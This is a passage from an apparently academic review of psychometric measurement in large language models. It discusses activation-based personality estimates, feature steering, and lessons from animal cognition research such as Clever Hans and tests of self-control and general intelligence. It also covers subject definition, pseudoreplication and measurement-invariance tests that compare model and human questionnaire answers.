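Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found a similar match for the traits of fictional characters. Volunteers had given the characters 77 million ratings on scales such as "cowardly–brave". The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B act out both ends of each scale in invented scenarios, and took the average difference in its activations as the direction for that trait. Relations between the 385 directions correlated .77 with relations between the human ratings, and .71 after the researchers excluded comparisons between near-synonyms.

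The prompts named famous characters, so the model might have relied on what it had read about them. Without the names, the correlation fell from .78 to .64 on a smaller set of 220 traits, which suggests the names explain only part of the match.

The researchers then used the directions to estimate the personalities of 256 other characters from their quoted lines. For a typical character, the estimates correlated .33 with human ratings across all the traits. They were sometimes wrong when a character's way of speaking differed from their personality. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, though people see him as a warm companion. The directions seem to respond to how a character sounds. Geng and colleagues also say that finding a matching structure doesn't establish that the model uses it.

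### Reading a model's own traits from its activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to measure a model's own traits from its activations. For extraversion, they prompt the model to behave in an extraverted way, to avoid extraverted behaviour, and to answer neutrally. They record the average activations in each condition and calculate how far the neutral answers lie along the line from "avoid" to "express". Another language model rates the answers in the two extreme conditions from 0 to 100. The model's trait score is then

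score = s(avoid) + c · (s(express) − s(avoid)),

where *c* is the neutral position, limited to between 0 and 1. If the extreme answers get ratings of 10 and 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way along the line, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Measuring traits from activations gave much steadier scores than questionnaires in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers changed the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's extraversion score from activations had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for ratings of its free answers. But the average scores differed: 43 from activations, 48 and 67 from the questionnaires, and 59 from the free answers. The steadiness of the activation score doesn't show that it is correct.

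Ma and colleagues criticise questionnaires for mixing up role-play with a model's own dispositions. Their method still partly has this problem, because its scale is a line between two performances, acting unsociable and acting sociable. A score of 43 means that the model's neutral state is somewhat nearer the unsociable end. Whether a model's own extraversion, if it has any, lies on that line is an open question. The researchers acknowledge that the neutral state may lie off the line and that the judge's preferences can affect the scores. Their evidence supports their main claim that the method reduces variation between prompts.

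### Changing the representation and watching the behaviour

The causal account needs evidence that changing something inside the model changes its behaviour. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) provide some in *From Representations to Behaviors*, which studies an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

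For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers prepared 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active much more often for one side of the pairs. They then strengthened and weakened each candidate feature while the model answered open questions, and kept it only if the answers stayed coherent and shifted in line with the trait for at least one question. The chosen features still distinguished the two sides after the pairs were reworded, so they weren't just detecting particular words.

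Next, they adjusted the features while the model advised users in a separate set of realistic situations. The table shows how often the model chose advice that reflected a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Feature turned down | No change | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
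| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The effect was large for neuroticism and tiny for openness. At least 94% of the answers remained valid, meaning they were coherent and clearly chose an option. A cruder method, which added the average difference between two sets of activations, raised the neuroticism figure to 93% but left only 14% of the answers valid.

The same adjustments also changed the model's performance on a test of social skills. Turning up neuroticism made the model worse at following rules and pursuing goals, while turning up extraversion made it more expressive but worse at managing details. Zhang and colleagues consider these changes consistent with research on human personality. The effect is much broader than that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because one feature affects advice and social tasks that have little wording in common.

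### Why steering is weaker evidence than it looks

Steering means changing a model's activations to alter what it writes. A direction in those activations that steers a model towards anxious text might represent anxiety in the model, but it could also represent the idea of an anxious person. A novelist uses an understanding of anxiety to write a nervous character, and strengthening that understanding might make the character more nervous while the novelist stayed calm. The features in Zhang and colleagues' study respond to descriptions of how people react, as we would expect if they represented the idea.

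Steering also shows only that a direction can change the output, not that it normally does. Pressing down on a bathroom scale raises the reading, but that doesn't explain why two people got different readings when nobody was pressing. For a questionnaire score, researchers would need to show that activation along the direction varies without their intervention, that this variation predicts the answers, and that holding the activation constant removes the differences between them.

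Borsboom's claim is about differences between people, so applying it to models would require evidence about differences between models, and steering only creates differences within one. Suppose one model scores 2 for neuroticism and another scores 4. The first model's score might rise when someone turns up its neuroticism feature, but the gap between the two could still exist because they use the scale differently. To compare the models, researchers would also need to show that a feature in one corresponds to a feature in the other.

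Finally, the direction would have to play the role of anxiety, becoming more active when the model itself faces something like a threat and less active when the threat goes away. It should be less active when the model is only summarising a story about a worried stranger. If it met these conditions and affected the questionnaire answers, there would be a fairly good case that the questionnaire measures a functional counterpart of anxiety, though it would still be unsettled whether the model feels anything.

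Defenders of the causal account could respond to this lack of evidence by reserving words such as "reasoning" for humans. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because the words help describe and predict what models do. But usefulness can't settle whether a test measures something, for the reason Borsboom gives with the heavy box. Borsboom allows tests used only for prediction, without requiring them to measure an attribute. A company could therefore use a "reasoning" benchmark to predict how well a model will do the company's accounts, without deciding whether the model has an attribute that the benchmark measures.

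Another option is to identify the attribute with the behaviour itself. Freiesleben points out that this gives up the causal part of the account, since doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another. Only associations between behaviours remain, much as in a nomological network.

### What different claims need

On the interpretive account, the evidence researchers need depends on what they want to claim. Lin ranks claims about language models from least to most demanding, and uses the output "I am anxious" to show how the same words can support very different claims. It is a mistake to go straight from a plausible output to a psychological claim.

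The least demanding case is using the model as a tool. A psychologist might have a model write "I am anxious" as a sentence for an experiment, or use it to sort patients' diary entries by whether they express anxiety. The research is about the sentence or the patients, so it doesn't matter whether the model is anxious. For the sorting task, the psychologist should check that the model's labels agree with a trusted standard and stay stable when the prompt changes. If the model gives probabilities, they should be calibrated, so that labels assigned a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. If the psychologist turns the model's outputs into a new anxiety scale, the scale also needs internal consistency and the right correlations with other measures.

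Research about the model itself requires more evidence. Saying that a certain model tends to agree with "I am anxious" under certain prompts requires reliable measurement. Calling that tendency "anxiety" also requires evidence about the construct, and claiming that something caused the answers requires experimental controls. Suppose a model agrees more often after reading about a car crash. The crash might be responsible, but so might the text's length or negative vocabulary, and other models might not react the same way. Even if the crash is responsible, a story about somebody else's accident may not count as a threat to the model.

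When a model simulates people, its answer to "I am anxious" stands for what a person would say. If 30% of nurses agree with the statement, about 30% of the simulated nurses should agree too, and the match should hold when the prompt, the task or the human comparison group changes. Lin adds these requirements to those for behavioural description. Some of the requirements for behavioural description seem unnecessary here, though, because a model could predict nurses' answers accurately without having any stable tendencies as its default self. If the researcher wants to study how traits are related, the simulation must also reproduce those relations, and the models that Hsu and colleagues tested would make them look stronger than they are in people.

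Cognitive modelling is the most demanding use, because researchers want to learn from the model how human minds work. They might claim that a model produces "I am anxious" by a process similar to the one that leads a person to say it. Matching answers can't establish this, since different processes can give the same answer. Lin requires evidence that the model's computations or internal representations are informative about human cognition. The correspondence that Geng and colleagues found is relevant, but it concerns how people judge others' personalities. To use a language model as a cognitive model of anxiety, researchers would need to find a similar correspondence with how people become anxious, and show that the language model uses the matching structure to produce its answers.

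## How psychologists carried human constructs over to animals

Animal psychologists have long known that a subject can give the right answer by a process unlike a person's. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would say or write a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recount in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that Hans astonished many observers, including scientists, but was responding to subtle cues that von Osten gave without realising it.

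The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered the cues by changing the test conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the cues, because Hans usually got the answers right.

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1894, now called Morgan's canon: don't attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover this by accident while putting his head through the railings, but a visitor might have concluded that Tony understood latches. Morgan later clarified that the canon allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence for it. The canon therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the higher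 explanation, but finding out which explanation is right takes an experiment like Pfungst's.

### What "personality" and "boldness" came to mean

Definitions of human personality usually cover thoughts, feelings and desires as well as behaviour. A fish can't report any of these, so behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, adopted a narrower definition based on behaviour alone. *Animal personality* (Carter, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) defines personality as differences in behaviour between individuals that persist through time. On this definition, a fish has a personality if it is consistently quicker than other fish to leave its shelter.

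Psychologists who study animals mostly kept the word's meaning from human psychology. Carter and colleagues point out that even "trait" means different things to ecologists and psychologists. Ecologists use it for a measured and usually repeatable aspect of behaviour, while psychologists use it for a construct.

Even after researchers narrowed the definition of boldness to behaviour, it remained imprecise. Some define it as a tendency to take risks, especially in new situations. Others restrict it to risky situations and exclude reactions to novelty. A fish that swims up to an unfamiliar, harmless object could be bold by the first definition, but under the second its approach is not evidence for or against boldness.

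### Asking people who know the animal

Animals can't fill in a questionnaire, so some psychologists gave one to people who knew the animals. In *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, King and Figueredo (1997) collected ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. The raters agreed fairly well, with an overall reliability of .75 and values from .55 to .81 for single adjectives. A factor analysis produced six factors, of which five resembled the human Big Five and the sixth concerned dominance. The adjectives were related to one another in the same way in different zoos.

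If several keepers independently rate one chimpanzee as more sociable than another, the two animals probably differ in some way. But the six factors come from correlations between ratings on different adjectives, and these could partly reflect which traits the raters think go together. Someone who expects sociable individuals to be active might rate a sociable chimpanzee as active without paying much attention to how active it is.

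The choice of adjectives could also have shaped the result. Weiss, later King's doctoral student, recounts that King took 41 of the items from a list developed for the human Big Five. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny*, a 2022 manuscript, raises the possibility that the dominance factor comes from the way the items were written. Later versions of the questionnaire include "dominant", "submissive" and "bullying", with descriptions that refer to competition. One way to check is to have people rate other people on the primate questionnaire. If a separate dominance factor appeared there too, it might result more from the questionnaire than from ape personality.

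Later results for chimpanzees were similar but not identical. *Chimpanzees have five universal personality dimensions* (2013), a press release on research led by Hani Freeman, lists reactivity/undependability, dominance, openness, extraversion and agreeableness, with "methodical" as a possible sixth. Extraversion, agreeableness and openness appear in both studies, but neuroticism and conscientiousness don't appear under their human names in the later one, so the evidence that they carry over is weaker.

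Observers agree about as closely when they rate animals as when they rate people. Across 21 animal studies, the average correlation between observers was .52, while studies of people typically find about .50. Gosling, Kwan and John (2003) compared the two by studying dogs and their owners. They checked whether ratings were internally consistent, whether different raters agreed, and whether the ratings matched behaviour that independent observers had seen. By all three criteria, ratings of dogs were about as accurate as ratings of people.

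Checking ratings against behaviour is especially important because raters can agree for bad reasons. Two people may both call a dog fierce because of its breed. That explanation becomes less likely if strangers also see the dog growl more than other dogs in a standard situation, particularly if they don't know the earlier ratings. According to Carter and colleagues, research has firmly established that ratings of animals are related to their natural behaviour. Some evidence also links ratings to how animals respond in experiments.

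### Several tests with the same name

Behavioural ecologists usually test animals rather than ask people about them. To measure boldness, they might put an animal in an unfamiliar open space (an open-field test), time how long it takes to leave a shelter (an emergence test), or show it a strange object. Carter and colleagues collected cases in which such tests disagree.

| Animal | What the researchers compared | Result |
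|---|---|---|
| Guppies | Open-field, emergence and novel-object tests | The first two correlated with each other, but neither correlated with the novel-object test |
| Mountain chickadees | Exploring a new object and exploring a new environment | No correlation |
| Pumpkinseed sunfish | Reactions to a threatening new object and to new food | No correlation |
| Sticklebacks | Exploration next to a predator and next to an empty compartment | No significant difference |

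The researchers used the sticklebacks' behaviour to measure boldness, meaning how the fish respond to danger. But the fish behaved much the same when the compartment was empty as when it held a predator, so the researchers renamed the measure "exploration-avoidance". Without the empty compartment as a control, they might have kept calling it boldness.

A small change in procedure can alter what a test measures. An open-field test probably measures curiosity if the animal can enter the field from its home cage when it likes, but it is more likely to measure fear or anxiety if someone puts the animal there with no way out. Calling both results "exploration" would be a jingle fallacy.

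Tests that don't correlate may measure different traits, though they may also measure one trait that appears only in certain contexts. Carter and colleagues suggest adding a test of another trait. For example, if reactions to a new object correlate with aggression but not with exploration of a new place, the new-object test may be measuring boldness rather than exploration. Campbell and Fiske's matrix uses the same logic, but ecologists mostly measure traits by watching behaviour, so even their different tests may share sources of error.

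A test that suits one species may be wrong for another. An open space frightens an animal whose predators attack in the open, but may feel safe to one whose predators ambush it in dense vegetation. If researchers tested both in the same arena, the two species would experience different levels of threat even though the procedure was the same.

Voudouris and colleagues describe how an unsuitable test made dogs look less capable than they were. Early experiments suggested that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter moved food out of sight in a container, hid it in a new place and then showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs often failed to find the food. Later research showed that the container distracted them, so they tracked it instead of the food. Other tests using several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object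 permanence.

### Is self-control one ability?

Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, examined tests of inhibitory control, which includes the ability to suppress an automatic response. In the cylinder task, an animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and has to go round to the opening instead of bumping into the side. In the A-not-B task, it repeatedly finds food under cup A, then watches someone hide it under cup B and has to resist looking under A again.

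Earlier researchers had given the A-not-B and cylinder tasks to a total of 567 animals from 36 species. They found that species that did well on one task also tended to do well on the other. Völter and colleagues looked at individuals instead, using 192 animals from 15 species that had taken both tasks. Animals that passed the A-not-B task did slightly worse on the cylinder task than those that failed it, though the difference could have been due to chance.

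The two results are compatible. If one species is keener on the food than another, it may average higher on both tasks even if individuals' scores on the two tasks are uncorrelated within each species. Similarly, two benchmarks that correlate across families of language models may not measure one ability within each family.

The evidence against a single ability is limited because each animal had only one A-not-B trial, which is a noisy measure of self-control. Still, Völter and colleagues calculated that they had an 81% chance of detecting a difference of about a third in cylinder scores. They also cite studies of 30 dogs and 81 pheasants that found no correlation between similar tasks.

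The construct that psychologists carried over to animals is not very unified in people either. In a meta-analysis of more than 33,000 people, tests of executive functions (the abilities used to control attention and action, including inhibition) correlated only .15 with each other on average. The lack of agreement between tests in animals is therefore weak evidence that animals differ from people.

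Völter and colleagues recommend improving the tests by looking at the kind of mistake an animal makes. Researchers can add a third cup, C, that has never held food. An animal that wrongly looks under A is probably repeating an old habit, while one that looks under C may just be distracted. This distinction matters because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. New Caledonian crows, for instance, got much better at the A-not-B task after training in following a person's hands, which suggests that some of their failures had little to do with inhibition.

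Researchers would first establish that each species' mistakes follow the expected pattern, then check that individual scores are stable over time. Only after both steps, they would combine the tests into a battery that measures several abilities in several ways. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* reassuringly reports that task performance was stable over time and that differences between individual apes were reliable.

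### The dispute over general intelligence

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence that animals have a general factor like the human *g*. In mice, this factor usually accounts for 30–40% of the variation in test scores, compared with about 40% in people.

These percentages sound more impressive than they are. Many of the animal studies use the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variation as possible. If *k* tasks all have a correlation of *r* with one another, its share of the variation is

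(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k.

With five uncorrelated tasks, the first principal component would explain 20% of the variance. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) found an average correlation of .185 across 555 pairs of measures. If every pair of the five tasks correlated at .185, the first component would explain 35%, which is in the middle of the usual range for mice.

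The table compares some of the results that Burkart and colleagues list with the share we would expect from Poirier's average.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Share of first factor | Share expected if every correlation were .185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | 35% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 32% |
| Bowerbirds, first study | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 32% |
| Bowerbirds, second study | 11 | 6 | 44% | 32% |
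| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 32% |

Chance correlations also inflate the first factor in small samples, so a first factor that explains 44% of the variance in 11 birds is weak evidence. Poirier concludes that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

Burkart and colleagues warn against relying on these percentages, because more varied subjects produce a larger first factor. Across 62 primate species, which differ much more than mice in one laboratory, a general factor accounted for 65%. The 75% that researchers found across 156 language models may be high for a similar reason, if the models differed widely in size and training.

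Better evidence comes from outside the test battery. In 43 mice, differences in fear, senses and movement didn't explain the general factor. In other experiments, mice with higher scores did better on separate reasoning tasks, and training working memory raised the general factor. Burkart and colleagues say that researchers have hardly begun such checks within primate species, where confounds can be serious. For example, female marmosets and tamarins outperformed males at problem-solving, but a later study found no female advantage after accounting for whether the males were paying attention.

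Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees show a general factor. An analysis of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either group. A later study gave 99 chimpanzees a shortened version of the same battery and found a general factor. Retesting 86 of them two years later gave similar results. Völter and colleagues think the difference may come from the choice of tasks and statistical methods rather than from the chimpanzees.

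The different factors in chimpanzees and children are also relevant to measurement invariance, which requires a test to relate to its latent variable in the same way in two groups. Comparisons of their scores have another weakness. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that researchers who compare species make almost no attempt to control how they select their subjects, and rarely use even similar procedures when one of the species is human. Using similar procedures is in tension with the advice to redesign tests for each species, because a redesigned test may measure the ability better within a species but make scores harder to compare between species.

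Some critics reject the inference from correlations to an ability altogether. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled their reply *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that abilities that start out separate could become correlated without a common cause, by helping one another develop. The training results in mice are harder to dismiss, but they may show only that many tasks use working memory.

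### Proposals to test AI systems like animals

Voudouris and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from both Clever Hans and the dogs. As an example of the Clever Hans mistake, they describe image-recognition systems that matched or exceeded human accuracy but failed on images altered in ways people couldn't see. The systems had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. Someone who looked only at their accuracy on ordinary photographs could have concluded that they recognised objects as people do.

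Their example of the second mistake is arithmetic. A language model may receive a common number such as "100" as a single token, which can cause trouble with sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. In research from 2024, grouping the digits from right to left greatly improved models' accuracy. Part of the original failure therefore came from how the models received the numbers, much as the container had misled the dogs.

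*Just aware enough* (2026) similarly recommends testing different AI systems for the same abilities with tasks adapted to each system. It calls for a battery of tasks, since success on one doesn't show that a system has an ability under other conditions. It also notes that animal researchers still disagree about whether their adapted tasks measure the same ability in every species. AI researchers who adopt these methods would face the same problem.

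Morgan's canon is also harder to apply to a language model. Trial and error was plainly a simpler explanation than reasoning for Tony's behavior, but the alternative to reasoning in a model might be recalling and combining patterns from an enormous amount of text, which isn't obviously a "lower" process. Researchers can still test the two explanations against each other, but they can't use the canon to decide which to assume in the meantime.

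Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems differ from people in architecture and experience. AI systems also share no ancestry with us. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago and still have similar brains, so there is some reason to expect that similar behaviour has similar causes. We have no such reason with language models. Close kinship isn't required, since researchers also study cognition in bees and octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different from ours. But *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions whether distantly related animals have evolved the same general abilities. The case that language models have these abilities has to rest even more on experiments.

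Training on human text may be the most important difference between language models and animals as test subjects. Chimpanzees don't learn from human writing, so human ideas about which traits go together could have affected King and Figueredo's results only through the raters, and other researchers can check the ratings against what the chimpanzees do. A language model has learned those ideas itself, so they can affect both its answers to a questionnaire and the behaviour that researchers would use to check those answers. Nobody can remove that influence from a trained model in the way that Pfungst could stop Hans from seeing the questioner.

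## Whether a test has the same structure in people and in models

Researchers who give a questionnaire to language models have to decide what counts as one subject before they can ask whether the answers fit together the way people's answers do. Pfungst didn't face this problem with the horse Hans, nor did King and Figueredo with their 100 chimpanzees, because each animal was clearly one subject.

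### What counts as one subject

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 personality questionnaires that language models have filled in. They could have come from several sources.

| Source of the 1,000 questionnaires | Why the answers differ | What the researcher can generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| One version of one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times | Random choice of tokens | That version's answers to that prompt |
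| One version, answering as 1,000 described people | The descriptions, plus random choice | How that version portrays people |
| Five dated versions of one model, 200 runs each | Whatever the developer changed, plus random choice | Updates to that model |
| 20 models, 50 runs each | Differences between models, plus random choice | Other models like those 20 |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates the unit of observation, which is one answer to one item in one session, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of models, and the prompt condition in a comparison of prompts within one model. A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment gives 40 observations but is still one participant, and the same is true of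 a model that answers 40 prompts. Analysing each answer as if it came from a new participant is called pseudoreplication.

Repeated runs of one model can't show how models differ, even if each run starts a fresh conversation. Lin accepts that such runs may be independent draws from a model's distribution of answers, but they all come from the same distribution. Similarly, someone who rolls one die 1,000 times learns a lot about that die but can't tell how it differs from other dice.

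The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. With 20 models, 50 runs each and a ρ of .40, the design effect is 1 + .40 × 49 = 20.6. The 1,000 questionnaires are then worth about 1,000 / 20.6, or 49, independent ones. Collecting ten times as many runs from the same 20 models would raise this only to 50.

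Researchers can correct their statistics for this clustering, but the usual corrections need about 50 clusters to work well. *GYROval* reports that comparisons of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Models from one family also tend to share training data and methods, so ten models from two families provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Some researchers treat a single model as a whole population. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each run draws a different individual. The choice matters because nobody can validate a test on a single individual, as Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*.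 Lin thinks models are neither individuals nor populations in the usual sense, so researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions each time.

### Differences between people and processes within a person

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor found by comparing people, even in a good sample, need not correspond to a process within any one of them.

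In one thought experiment, Einstein takes an intelligence test and has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries out some rules in working memory, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account of his answer doesn't mention general intelligence, a concept psychologists use to explain why some people get more items right than others.

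Borsboom and colleagues think the statement "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" is really a comparison between people, meaning that somebody less intelligent would have scored lower. We know how to make Einstein taller, and in platform shoes he can reach the same shelves as a taller person, but nobody has shown that intelligence works like this.

The inference from groups to individuals would be safer if each person's answers, repeated over time, had the same factor structure as the differences between people. But a factor model's good fit to the differences between people doesn't make this likely. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which some simulated people had one factor and others had two or more. A simple factor model still fitted the differences between them very well.

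Finding the same structure across language models wouldn't show that any one model has the trait. If the answers of 200 models fit the Big Five, we would know that the models differ from one another on five dimensions. Those dimensions might reflect five differences in how companies train their models, and we still wouldn't know what produces the answers inside a particular model.

A failed match wouldn't rule out a trait either. If the leading chatbots were all equally agreeable, a factor analysis across them wouldn't find agreeableness, however strong it was. An analysis of 1,000 runs of one model would also miss it, because a constant trait can't make answers rise and fall together. Similarly, Borsboom and colleagues expect that if one person with highly stable traits answered the same questionnaire many times, most of the variation would be error.

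Psychologists can't properly test whether a questionnaire has the same structure across people as it has across situations within one person, because each person would have to answer it repeatedly without remembering the previous times. A language model can do this if each repetition starts a new conversation. Researchers could put 50 models in the same 200 situations, give each one a questionnaire after every situation, and compare the structure across models with the structure across situations within each model. So far, evidence about models' internals often comes from very few models. Geng and colleagues found their match with human ratings only in Qwen 2.5 7B, and no one has tested whether other models share it.

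### Three levels of measurement invariance

Suppose researchers have settled on their subjects and want to compare models' scores with people's. The test then has to be measurement invariant, relating to the trait in the same way in both groups. A simple factor model describes the answer to one item as

x = τ + λη + ε.

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is the subject's level of the trait. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, including chance.

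| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The overall pattern of factors |
| Metric | The pattern and the loadings λ | How strongly the trait is related to other things |
| Scalar | The pattern, the loadings λ and the intercepts τ | Average levels of the trait |

Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, with η = 0.5, and both respond to the item "I am the life of the party". The loading is 1 for both, but the intercept τ is 2 for people and 3 for models. Ignoring random error, the person's answer is 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the model's is 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. Scalar invariance fails because the intercepts differ, so the model looks one point more extraverted although the trait is the same.

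If the loadings differ, score differences within one group are hard to compare with those within the other. Suppose λ is 1 for people and 2 for models. Raising η from 0.5 to 1 then adds half a point to a person's answer and a whole point to a model's. Two models would seem twice as far apart as two people with the same difference in η.

Often only some items work differently for people and models. One item in Peereboom and colleagues' questionnaire is "People sometimes tell me that I'm too stubborn." A model in a fresh conversation might disagree because nobody has told it anything yet. It would then score as more agreeable on this item than an equally agreeable person. Psychologists call this item bias, or differential item functioning. If one intercept out of ten is a point too high, the average score rises by only 0.1. Researchers can drop the item or estimate its intercept separately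 for each group.

A shift that affects every item equally is harder to detect. In the example with loadings of 1, raising every intercept by one point has the same effect on the answers as raising η by one unit. The statistical test detects a shift only when some items move more than others. Reverse-keyed items help reveal a general habit of agreeing, because that habit raises the trait score on some items and lowers it on others.

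To run the test, researchers fit the same factor model to both groups, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then requiring equal loadings, and finally requiring equal intercepts as well. After adding each requirement, they check how much worse the model fits. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the model reproduces the relations between items well. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of advice on saving water and energy, uses a limit of .01 per step for changes in the CFI and two other measures of fit.

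*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares simulated men and women. The CFI was .954 with only the pattern of factors held equal. It fell by .001, to .953, when the loadings were also held equal, and by another .021, to .932, when the intercepts were too. Going by the CFI, researchers could compare how the trait relates to other things in the two groups, but they would have little basis for comparing the average scores. The comparison doesn't show whether simulated men answer like real ones, because a language model generated both groups.

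Measurement invariance also assumes that both groups have the trait. Sühr and colleagues define it for a population of individuals who all have the trait. Among those with the same level of it, group membership should make no difference to their answers. So testing for invariance can show that a questionnaire works differently in models, but finding invariance wouldn't prove that models have a personality.

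### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues first presented their study in 2023 and published it in 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In their first experiment, they gave the models a 50-statement test of the Big Five personality traits and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online.

The models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". To measure this, the researchers reversed the scores on the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of these reversed scores from the average for the other items. A program that always answered 5 would get 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reversed ones, a difference of 4. The human average was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

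The two higher figures would be very unusual for a person. GPT-4's figure is less unusual, since about one person in nine had a stronger tendency to agree. But even a modest tendency to agree makes a model's extraversion score depend on how many items describe extraversion and how many describe introversion. A fair comparison with people would have to separate this tendency from extraversion itself.

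For the second experiment, the researchers used the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. Without personas, most items got the same answer every time, even when the researchers raised the temperature of the GPT models to 1. They needed answers that varied, so they had each model answer as 100 different personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga and meditates.

The table shows the results when each item was presented in a new conversation. Alpha measures internal consistency, and a CFI of at least .95 usually counts as acceptable.

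| Respondents | Average alpha | Average CFI, one factor for each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .85 | .47 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 (on the 50-item test) |

In people, the items of this inventory form five fairly clean groups. None of the models showed that pattern, although GPT-4 came closest, and keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation didn't produce it. Because the five-factor model didn't fit any language model's answers, Sühr and colleagues had no reason to compare loadings or intercepts with those of people. They concluded that the inventory is not measurement invariant between people and these models.

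Internal consistency can be misleading. Llama 2's answers had nearly the same alpha as people's, but a single factor described them very badly. Alpha is a meaningful measure of a trait's reliability only if the items reflect one trait.

The human figures also fall short of .95, so missing that threshold isn't enough to show that models are different. The gap between the human and model figures is better evidence. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts raised the average fit for people to .90 but lowered GPT-4's to .50. Adding a factor for the habit of agreeing brought the human data to or near an acceptable fit, but the calculation never reached a solution for the models' answers.

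The design may still have made the models look worse than they are. A hundred questionnaires are few for a 60-item factor model, and small samples tend to lower the CFI. The personas are a bigger problem. Knowing that someone is a vegan who meditates tells us little about whether they are tidy or anxious, so a model has to guess most of the answers. The experiment therefore tests how these models fill in a thin description of a person, rather than directly testing whether the default model has traits.

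### Four hundred answers from one model

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population, without using personas. They collected about 400 sets of answers each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, choosing a temperature between 0 and 1 at random for each set. They compared these with answers from 365 people from a representative British sample.

The people and the models answered the same two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six traits, including honesty-humility, with ten items each. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on traits such as sadistic cruelty and entitlement. It came out after the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so those two models couldn't have memorised it.

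The average scores alone would have been alarming, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting what one feels entitled to. GPT-4's honesty scores correlated negatively with all four dark traits, as they do in people, so that model would have looked reassuringly normal.

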